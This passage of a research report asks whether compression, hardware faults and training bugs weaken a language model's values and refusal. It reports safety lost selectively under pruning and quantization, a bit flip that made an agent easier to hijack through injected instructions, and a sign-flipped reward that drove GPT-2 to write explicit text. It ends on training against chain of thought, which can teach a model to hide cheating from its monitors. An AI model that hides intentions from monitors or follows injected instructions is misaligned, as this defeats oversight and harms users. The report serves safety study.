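The remaining cause of self-repair is rescaling. Before it calculates the logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

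Self-repair is usually incomplete. McGrath and colleagues found that it was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logits. They also showed that it doesn't require dropout, since their model was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text in several model families and found that repair varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes there was hardly any repair, and sometimes the model predicted the right token more strongly than before the damage. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

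A damaged model can appear to repair itself without having learned to do so. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even when the model is undamaged. The reversal is stronger when the previous layer has written more. If a researcher weakens a layer, the next one has less to reverse, so some apparent repair should follow automatically.

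### Does self-repair improve with size?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair in models of different sizes. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A small set of heads retrieves the right name, and the researchers damaged those heads. They measured the effect on the gap between the logits of the two names, and accounted for it with the equation

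$$H = D - R - B - N$$

D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose, and H is the harm that reaches the output. R is the gain from weaker opposition, B is the extra contribution from all the other components, and N is the effect of rescaling. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of self-repair, of which B accounted for 0.51 and R for 0.32.

They then compared Pythia models after the same damage, a loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million weights, recovered the whole loss and slightly more. The largest, with 12 billion, was still 0.38 logits short at the output. One reason is that the smaller model normally suppressed the right answer by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so it could recover much more by reducing that suppression.

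Compression produced the same kind of repair. When the researchers rounded ten heads of the smallest model to four bits, using deliberately poor settings, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. Repair was again weaker in larger models.

This does not necessarily contradict the evidence that larger models are sturdier, such as the wider basins of the larger Qwen2.5 models, because Gupta and colleagues compared models that had suffered equal damage. The same compression method may do less damage to a large model, even if that model then recovers a smaller share of what it lost. The study also covered only one narrow task.

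None of these self-repair experiments tested refusal. Rushing and Nanda noticed that some heads with very basic functions, such as continuing a repeated pattern, did not seem to benefit from self-repair, so refusal may not either.

### Parts that a model cannot lose

Apple's *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single "super weight" can destroy a model's ability to write. Perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on ability tests fell to the level of guessing. In Llama-7B, removing thousands of other unusually large weights did little harm, even though some were larger than the super weight. The super weight matters because it produces a very large activation that persists through the later layers and keeps common filler words improbable. Without the super weight, those words become more likely and meaningful words less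 likely.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models. The perplexity of OLMo-7B rose from 9.6 to 42,024. Yet its score on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73% to 61%, so a developer relying on that test could have missed that the model could no longer write. In five other models, the researchers removed the largest weights and saw no effect. That is weak evidence that those models lack super weights, because size alone does not identify one.

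Larger models have similar weaknesses. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, silenced between three and ten critical neurons in each of several models. The three models with at least 70 billion weights then scored zero on all seven ability tests. Silencing some of the critical neurons had little effect, but silencing the whole set caused a sudden collapse. A model can therefore be close to failure while its test results still look normal.

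Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* found that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and uninformative. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested individual weights in several mixture-of-experts models, and only the Qwen3 model became incoherent. Wesel suspects that the others are sturdier because their training spreads work more evenly across experts, but did not test this.

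These results show that a very small fault can make a large model collapse, but not whether losing an expert could remove refusal while leaving the model fluent.

### The small share that safety depends on

Ordinary models provide better evidence of selective loss. Wei et al. (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that safe behaviour depends on roughly 3% of a model's weights, and that these are largely distinct from the weights that make it useful. Removing them therefore mainly harms safety, which suggests that a network's values and abilities need not weaken together.

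Random damage would not necessarily have the same effect. In a model with seven billion weights, 3% is 210 million. Losing a random 1% of all weights would remove about two million of these and leave 208 million in place. Refusal would disappear only if it needed nearly all of them, and it survives small amounts of random noise, which suggests that it doesn't. Changes that fall disproportionately on this 3% are a greater risk, whether or not anyone intends this.

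Protecting those weights isn't a complete solution either. Wei et al. found that further training could still weaken a model's safety even when they limited how it could change the critical regions. Refusal evidently depends both on what those regions contain and on how the rest of the network uses them.

Removing a small share of weights can also damage ability first. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) tried to make models safer by removing weights. Removing 3% in a single pass cut the model's usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70 and made it only modestly safer. A more gradual procedure gave a better balance between usefulness and safety. The percentage of weights removed is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will lose its values or its abilities.

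### Which goes first under compression

Besides quantization, engineers compress models by pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Quantization usually does the least harm to ability. In *ACE-Compression* (2026), the original Qwen2.5-32B scored 88% on an exam-style knowledge test, three copies quantized to 4 bits scored 87% to 88%, and a pruned copy scored 63%.

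An early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), tested eight aspects of trustworthiness and found that moderate quantization was mostly harmless, according to the summary in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026). The same summary cites a 2026 study by Prasad and Pal in which ordinary 4-bit quantization made little difference to the safety of most models. Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, had larger effects in that study.

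von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared all three kinds of compression on both ability and reliability. Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives a selection of their results as percentages of the original model's score, so 100 means no change. AWQ and GPTQ are two methods of 4-bit quantization. Wanda is a pruning method that here removes half of the weights, either freely or in a fixed pattern that suits the hardware. Low-Rank Clone and Minitron are distilled models.

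| Compressed model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AWQ | 99 | 95 | 93 | 93 | 103 | 100 |
| Qwen, GPTQ | 99 | 99 | 94 | 87 | 72 | 100 |
| Qwen, Wanda (free) | 90 | 79 | 94 | 77 | 58 | 98 |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 92 | 57 | 96 | 72 | 124 | 95 |
| Llama, AWQ | 100 | 87 | 91 | 98 | 68 | 100 |
| Llama, GPTQ | 100 | 81 | 93 | 84 | 77 | 99 |
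| Llama, Wanda (free) | 84 | 40 | 89 | 101 | 85 | 89 |
| Llama, Wanda (pattern) | 61 | 31 | 56 | 96 | 94 | 72 |
| Llama, Minitron-Width | 95 | 61 | 54 | 84 | 75 | 86 |

Removing or compressing parts of a model can damage its values more than its abilities, or the reverse. The GPTQ copy of Qwen kept 99% of its knowledge and reasoning scores but only 87% of its safety score and 72% of its fairness score. In the freely pruned Llama model, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 77% to 19%, while the safety score did not fall. The AWQ copy of Qwen changed little. AWQ and GPTQ both use four bits per weight, yet GPTQ did more damage to safety in both models, so the number of bits alone does not determine how much safety is lost.

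Across all 17 combinations of model and method, von Rad and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how much ability and how much safety a compressed model kept (−0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not statistically significant. With only 17 cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Even so, its results give developers no reason to assume that a compressed model with a good ability score is still safe.

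The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model that became too cautious could gain on the first two and lose on the third with little change in its total. Some scores may also have stayed high because the models had become less capable. The Llama model with half its weights removed in a fixed pattern kept 96% of its safety score but only 44% of its score for following instructions.

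### Moral judgement and refusal

Readers can use the ethics scores to compare refusal with moral judgement. The scores draw on collections of questions about whether an act is wrong or which of two actions is better, including ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and MoralChoice. They also cover a model's understanding of its own role and capabilities.

Von Rad and colleagues report that ethics, truthfulness and robustness to altered inputs, unlike safety, correlated strongly with ability (0.73 to 0.90). The GPTQ copy of Qwen kept its full ethics score while its safety score fell by 13%. The pattern-pruned Llama model lost 28% of its ethics score but only 4% of its safety score.

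A likely explanation is that most questions about right and wrong test knowledge. A model can answer them by recalling what people generally think, just as it can recall facts about geography. Refusal concerns how the model acts when someone asks for help. A compressed model might therefore still say that an act is wrong but help with it anyway, so a developer can't use moral questions to check whether refusal has survived.

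### What averages conceal

Compressing a model can change many of its individual answers while barely changing its average bias score. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a study by Hua and colleagues that tested 50 quantized models for social bias. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, but the switches mostly cancelled out, so average bias scores changed by less than 2%. Effects on particular demographic groups differed by as much as 18.6%. Answers the original model had been uncertain about were three to eleven times as likely to switch as those it had been confident about.

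Damage inside the model can also go unnoticed. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Duan (2026) in which a 7-bit copy of a small Gemma model had slightly better perplexity than the original, although quantization had degraded 18.7% of the active internal features.

Effects become clearer under extreme compression. *QuantiBias* (2026) tested increasingly compressed copies of Qwen3.6-27B in eight languages. Its measure of bias rose from 4.2% to 5.3%, and then to 7.8% in a one-bit copy. When the model reasoned before answering, the figures were 2.3%, 2.3% and 3.0%, so reasoning prevented most of the increase. This gives some support to the suggestion that reasoning might also make refusal more robust, though bias and refusal are different behaviours.

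Very small models may become vulnerable with less compression. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights refused a harmful request at full precision, but its 4-bit copy complied in full. A single prompt is weak evidence. The same paper reports that pruning 10% or 20% of weights severely destabilised safety, which changed abruptly instead of declining steadily.

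### Why compression preserves some things better than others

Von Rad and colleagues suggest that knowledge survives compression so well because developers judge compression methods mainly by tests of knowledge, and have gradually tuned them to pass. The text used to guide compression also affects what survives. Pruning methods such as Wanda run sample text, usually from ordinary web pages, through the model to decide which weights to keep. When the researchers used mathematics and science questions instead, a pruned Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 37% to 55%, and its knowledge scores held up. The same change did not significantly help quantized models.

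Ordinary web pages contain few harmful requests for a model to refuse, so a pruning method that uses them to choose which weights to keep may remove the ones needed for refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested a remedy on three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The method removes 30% of the model but protects the parts that matter for safe behaviour whenever a prompt looks harmful. Refusal rates on jailbreak prompts were up to 50% higher than with an existing pruning method that used the same amount of computation.

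## Can failing hardware change how a model behaves?

Hardware faults happen without warning, whereas engineers choose to compress a model and can test the compressed copy before releasing it. A particle from space can flip a bit in a memory chip, and a processor with a manufacturing defect or worn circuits can miscalculate. Computers detect many of these errors and either correct them or stop. When hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error, engineers call it silent data corruption.

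Researchers have measured in some detail what such errors do to a model's abilities. Hardly anyone has measured what they do to its values.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

Many language models store their weights in a format called bfloat16, which uses 16 bits for each number: one for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. If the sign bit is s, and the exponent and fraction bits spell the whole numbers E and F, the value is

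$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{F}{128}\right)$$

This gives 0.5 when s = 0, E = 126 and F = 0. Flipping a single bit changes it as follows:

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5039 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

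The top exponent bit counts for 128 in E, so switching it on multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. This bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all of a model's weights. Flipping any of the other 15 bits leaves such a weight below 2, so only a flip in the top exponent bit can make it extremely large.

Other formats limit the damage. Float16 has five exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into only 32,768. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, so no flip can push it outside its normal range. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) ranked formats by how well models recover from a flipped bit, with integers first, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Quantization weakens refusal in some models, but quantizing weights to integers also makes a model more resistant to flipped bits.

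### How an error travels through the layers

A layer multiplies each incoming activation by a weight and adds up thousands of these products. If a fault changes one weight by ΔW, the sum changes by

$$\Delta y = x\,\Delta W,$$

where x is the activation that the weight multiplies. Suppose that x is 1 and the weight is 0.5. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the sum by 0.004, and flipping the sign changes it by 1. For a more typical weight of 0.02, a flipped sign changes the sum by only 0.04. The result then joins the running total to which every layer adds. At the end, the model often only needs the right token to score higher than its rivals, so a small error rarely alters a word.

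Flipping the top exponent bit of the 0.5 makes the sum jump to about 10³⁸, close to the largest number that bfloat16 can hold, and later steps soon overflow to infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. A huge number can ruin the output even if it doesn't overflow, because models rescale the running total before each layer, and one enormous entry then shrinks all the others to almost nothing.

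Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in three open float16 models with four to nine billion weights, and measured the effect on 13 tests of ability. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about four percentage points on multiple-choice tests and five on mathematics and programming. The drop could be much larger than these averages, depending on the bit's position. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a flip in the top exponent bit cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi model from 84% to 63%, while a flip anywhere else left it at 80% or more.

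Errors in the early and middle layers tended to fade, while those in the last three or four did more damage because few layers remained to dilute them. Within a layer, some steps weaken an error by spreading it across more numbers, and others concentrate it into fewer. Corrupted weights did less harm in mixture-of-experts models, because a fault in an idle expert has no effect. The exception is the small component that assigns tokens to experts, where a single error can send a token to the wrong ones.

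The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. On multiple-choice tests, a one-off calculation error did the most harm when it occurred as the model chose its first token, which was usually the answer itself. In longer replies, a corrupted weight generally did more harm than a one-off error because it affected every later token. Huang and colleagues also injected faults at many points in the solution to one mathematics problem. Faults at most points had little effect, but at two points they reduced accuracy by up to 10%, probably because those tokens carried a number or a step that the rest of the solution relied on.

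### How often hardware goes wrong silently

Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has published a similar rate. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty graphics processors (GPUs) in 35 million GPU-hours of training, or about one incident every eight days for a job that uses 10,000 GPUs. The three companies used different hardware and counting methods, and none could count the errors it failed to detect.

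All the incidents that Lei and colleagues found came from lasting defects that recurred on the same GPUs, and most triggered no alarms in the training software. In one case, a faulty GPU usually returned the correct answer to a multiplication, −8.58 × 10²⁰, but occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

Another ByteDance study, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 23 defective GPUs from the company's training clusters. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training work, and 13 had caused trouble during live training. The researchers restored training to a saved point and repeated the same steps with the same data. Healthy GPUs then produce results identical to the last bit, so any difference comes from a defect. Some defective GPUs gave a wrong result on every replay, and others on as few as one in 100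 million.

Many of these defects appear only with particular operations and ranges of numbers, so standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Defects also develop with age. Only a quarter of the cases were found before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year of use.

Error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit in a stored number and detect two, but it cannot check whether a processor added correctly. ByteDance's GPUs had such memory, and Zheng and colleagues ruled it out as the source of the errors. The usual cause is a worn or badly made processor that repeats its mistakes. Cosmic rays are a lesser cause. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes silent errors from radiation as comparatively rare on the ground. Research by Meta, summarised in ZenML's *LLMOps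 database*, found silent faults in about one device per thousand, against a historical rate of one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays.

### Faults during training

Developers monitor a model's training through the loss, a measure of its prediction error. Some hardware faults make the loss spike. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same saved point on the same cluster. The loss spiked in at least six of them, at varying steps, whereas a programming mistake would normally cause trouble at the same step each time. Other faults leave the loss looking normal while the weights drift from the values they would otherwise have reached.

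Ma and colleagues, who worked with Amazon's cloud division, observed model weights drifting during training on real faulty hardware. They paired 15 machines that had failed the company's tests with 15 healthy ones, and each pair trained the same model on the same data in the same order. The software also fixed the order of every calculation, so any difference had to come from the hardware. The error in a single training step never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient. The loss was almost identical on all the machines, but the weights moved steadily apart. On one faulty machine, the weights matched its healthy partner's exactly for 450 steps and then diverged quickly.

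The weights drifted at a similar rate on most of the machines, although some machines made errors millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues infer that a hardware error starts the drift by slightly changing the course of training, and that training itself then widens the gap between the affected model and one trained without errors.

A second experiment suggests this drift usually does not reduce a model's ability. The researchers fine-tuned a Mistral model with seven billion weights on several question-answering tasks. On one reading test, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.8%. Shuffling the training data differently gave 89.5% and changed 6.7% of the answers. All but one of the faulty machines produced models that scored between 89.7% and 90.8%, with at most 6.2% of answers changed. A faulty machine therefore typically made no more difference than a new shuffle. The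 one exception scored zero because its loss spiked near the end of training, whereas on other machines the spikes came earlier and the model had time to recover.

If the same holds for values, silent drift should alter them about as much as reshuffling the training data does. A late spike is more worrying because alignment training comes last and can be short, so the model has little time to recover, although a spike that left it failing every question would be easy to notice. Both points are inferences, since nobody in these studies did alignment training on faulty hardware and then tested refusal.

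A larger set of simulated faults comes from Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*. They simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, recorded the wrong numbers that each would produce, and injected those errors into 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of them faulty. Between 57% and 76% of runs, depending on the number format and model, ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. For the smaller model, the outcomes were:

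| Number format | Unchanged | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (float16) | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

Training runs in the 8-bit format crashed most often but almost never produced a finished model with altered perplexity. A crash is the safer outcome for values, because nobody deploys a model that failed to train. Faults had no detectable effect on perplexity when they struck at most 1% of training steps, but they caused damage when they struck 5% or more.

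Some models did worse than fault-free models on two language tests, even though their loss had recovered or had never looked wrong. This is less reassuring than the Amazon result, though part of the drop may be ordinary variation, which Ma and colleagues measured by reshuffling their data.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits inside the GPU's multiplication instructions while training small Llama-style models. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Their smallest model normally reached a perplexity of about 74 after 1,000 steps. Perplexity was unchanged when faults occurred in one step out of 1,000, but it rose to 76 with faults in one step out of 100, to 118 with faults in one out of ten, and to about 1,600 with faults in every step. They stress that these fault rates are far higher than those in real training.

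They also found that a common safeguard against large gradients can waste a training step. When the gradient's length ‖G‖ exceeds a limit τ, the software shrinks the gradient by multiplying it by τ/‖G‖. If a flipped bit makes the length infinite, this factor becomes zero and the model learns nothing from that step. A large cluster combines the gradients from all its GPUs, so one faulty GPU could waste the work thousands of others did for that step.

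The two simulation studies differ on which part of training is most fragile. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors did lasting harm almost only in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass, which makes the predictions, were among the most damaging. Their simulated defects could corrupt a whole block of results at once, which may explain the difference. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, found that the damage correlates strongly with how stable the training is.

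### Faults in a finished model

After training ends, there are no further training steps to correct a corrupted weight. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. They flipped about three bits in every 10,000, or roughly 200,000 per trial. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 trials (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

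The researchers then narrowed down the flips in some of the failed trials and found single bits that could cause the collapse. In the cases they traced, the corrupted weights all multiplied the same activation, which reached a value of about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. By the formula above, an error in one of those weights has about 30 times the effect of the same error in a weight that multiplies an activation of 0.2. As with Apple's super weights, a highly redundant model can still have a few places where one small fault makes it collapse.

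*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing values. Agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In each faulty run, the researchers picked one weight at random and flipped two of its bits, because error-correcting memory would normally repair a single flip. They compared more than 4,300 faulty runs with over 2,400 clean ones, using two Qwen models with 27 billion weights and IBM's Granite model with 30 billion.

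Many faults had no visible effect on the outcome. On a set of smart-home tasks, the older Qwen model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Some faults made a model repeat a single token until it hit its length limit, and no agent recovered from that. After a few faults, the agent still wrote fluently but made mistakes, such as misreading a number, changing a transaction without good reason or sending a report to the wrong place.

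Two of the tests are relevant to values. One places the agent in situations where it can choose a seriously harmful action. The other, AgentDojo, hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads and measures how often the agent follows them.

| Model | Harmful actions, clean → faulty | Attacks that succeed, clean → faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% → 42.2% | 32.7% → 32.5% |
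| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% → 3.4% | 2.6% → 3.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% → 4.5% | 51.3% → 49.7% |

On average, random faults made almost no difference to attacks. Harmful actions rose in one model and fell slightly in the other two. The percentages are consistent with as few as 18 clean runs per model, and with so few runs, chance could easily produce a gap of nine points. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effect of faults from normal variation between runs.

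One fault, however, apparently made Qwen3.6-27B much easier to hijack without making it less competent, which is selective loss. The researchers took a copy of the model that had given in to an attack after two bits were flipped in a single weight, and ran it on all the AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, and on tasks set in a workplace chat program the rate rose from 57% to 92%. The model's score on legitimate tasks went from 56% to 58%. The researchers picked this fault because it had caused a failure, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

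This is very little evidence. It comes from one study of three models, and the study did not test whether a model still refuses harmful requests from its own users. The other experiments in this section measured only perplexity or accuracy.

### Could a cosmic ray turn a good system bad?

It is easy to imagine a cosmic ray flipping one bit and turning a well-behaved AI system malicious. For values stored in learned weights, this is very unlikely, because a coherent change of values normally requires many coordinated changes. The ten steps of harmful training that removed refusal from Qwen2.5-7B moved its weights only about 0.07 in total. Flipping the sign of one weight of 0.02 moves the model 0.04, which is more than half as far, but the whole movement is in a single weight. If the harmful direction is spread evenly over seven billion weights, the flip moves the model along it by

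$$\frac{0.04}{\sqrt{7 \times 10^{9}}} \approx 0.0000005,$$

which is about 150,000 times too little. If the harmful direction involved only the 3% of weights on which safety mostly depends, the movement would still be about 26,000 times too small. A flip in the top exponent bit moves the model much further, but it usually wrecks everything else as well. No effect or a collapse is therefore much more likely than a competent system with bad aims.

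One reasonable objection is that a language model has already learned many ways of behaving, so a fault might shift it from one to another without building new values. Huang and colleagues saw something similar when faults caused DeepSeek's model to switch from English to Chinese, the two main languages of its training data. If the Assistant is one of many characters that a model can simulate, a fault might in principle favour a different one. The hijacked Qwen model also shows that a fault in one weight can weaken a safeguard without ruining the model. But that fault only made the model easier for an attacker to steer, and none of these experiments produced a model that competently pursued the opposite of what its developers intended.

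A brief fault could also turn a refusal into compliance by changing its opening word, but only in that one reply.

Ordinary code lacks the protection that a model gets from spreading its values over billions of weights. A program may store the setting that turns on a content filter as one bit, and if that bit flips, the system runs normally but with the filter off. Flipping the sign of the number that multiplies a whole reward would make the system seek what it should avoid, whereas flipping the sign of one weight usually does nothing. A random particle is still unlikely to hit such a critical bit, since the weights alone of a seven-billion-weight model in bfloat16 fill 112 billion bits. A programmer's mistake is a much more likely cause, because programmers edit these settings directly.

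## Can mistakes in training install the wrong values?

A mistake in training code can change a model's values more thoroughly than failing hardware can. A flipped bit changes the weights once, usually in no meaningful direction, while a training program adjusts billions of weights together, thousands of times, towards whatever its code rewards. If the code rewards the wrong thing, training can produce a competent model with the wrong aims. AI companies have described several such mistakes, including one in which the model learned to do the opposite of what its developers wanted.

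### A reward with the wrong sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used human judgments to train GPT-2, an early language model. In one task, GPT-2 had to continue a short passage from a book in a positive, happy tone. Human raters picked the best continuation from each set of four, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. This normally worked well. With about 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

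OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug, introduced when the code was reorganised, that reversed the sign of the reward. Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful, so the bug made such text the most highly rewarded. GPT‑2 soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep while the training ran and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

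The clear rule against explicit text probably made the outcome worse. Because raters had firm instructions to reject such text, the reward model could learn to recognise it, and the reversed reward then made it an equally clear target for GPT-2.

### Why GPT-2 stayed fluent

A reversed reward would not usually produce readable text. A reward model is only reliable for writing similar to what it learned from, so a model that chases a high score without any other constraint tends to drift into nonsense. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 that way on an automatic measure of positive sentiment, it wrote strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model's writing departed from the original's:

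$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

Here y is a continuation and r(y) is its score from the reward model. The model in training gives y the probability π(y), the original model gave it ρ(y), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the model's own writing is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

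Suppose the bug had only reversed the whole of R:

$$-R(y) = -r(y) + \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The penalty would then have become a bonus for text that the original model would almost never write, and gibberish is the least likely text of all. GPT-2 chooses each token from a list of 50,257. Continuations in this task were 24 tokens long, and for a random string of that length, −ln ρ(y) averages at least 24 × ln 50,257, or about 260. A model that always wrote that string would have π(y) = 1, so even with β at 0.1 its bonus would be about 26. The researchers had scaled r to have a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary text, so gibberish would easily have outscored any offensive sentence.

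But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Two reversals cancelled each other on the penalty, while the single reversal of r remained:

$$R_{\text{bug}}(y) = -r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

This reading fits OpenAI's remark that flipping only the reward would usually produce incoherent text, although other arrangements of the two signs in the code could have had the same effect. Training now favoured the text raters disliked most while keeping GPT-2 close to natural language.

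The effect on the ideal result of training follows from a short derivation. Take the distribution

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the average reward gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^{*}(y)}.$$

The last sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so the average reward is highest when π = π\*. The best model under the correct code therefore gives each text a probability proportional to ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β). The bug changes this to ρ(y)·exp(−r(y)/β), because it replaces r with −r.

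An invented example with three possible texts and β = 1 shows how much difference this makes:

| Text | Reward | Original model | Correct training | Reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1 | 60% | 83.9% | 17.5% |
| Neutral | 0 | 30% | 15.4% | 23.8% |
| Offensive | −2 | 10% | 0.7% | 58.7% |

The probability of the offensive text rises from 0.7% to 59% and would reach 93% with a weaker penalty of β = 0.5. Nonsense stays rare in both cases because both formulas start from ρ, which gives it almost no probability.

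This was a full inversion. The model was small and wrote a sentence at a time, so no one was harmed. But many later training methods also combine a learned reward with a penalty for drifting from an earlier model, so the mistake is not specific to GPT-2.

Raters could have seen the problem while the researchers slept, but they had no way to halt the training. OpenAI suggested giving raters something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

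### When the reward sees the reasoning

Other mistakes affect whether developers can tell what a model is aiming at. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and developers monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. This works only if the model has no incentive to leave those signs out. If a model earns less reward whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn either to stop cheating or to cheat without mentioning it.

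Anthropic's policy is to calculate training rewards without using the model's reasoning, or chain of thought. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, to clarify that it still did not train on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that an error had broken this rule for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (scored attempts at a task), the code that computed the reward had access to the model's reasoning. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

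The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it must have existed before Anthropic (2026) published the Opus 4.6 system card in February 2026, at least two months before the disclosure on 7 April. Anthropic judged that the errors it had found in developing Mythos Preview, including this one, posed no significant safety risk in a model of that ability, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

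Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting this happen more than once. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, points to an earlier, separate error that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority.

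Redwood argues that the larger error would have been easy to find. If somebody had inspected 100 random examples of what the reward code received, the chance of seeing at least one exposed chain of thought would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{100} \approx 99.98\%.$$

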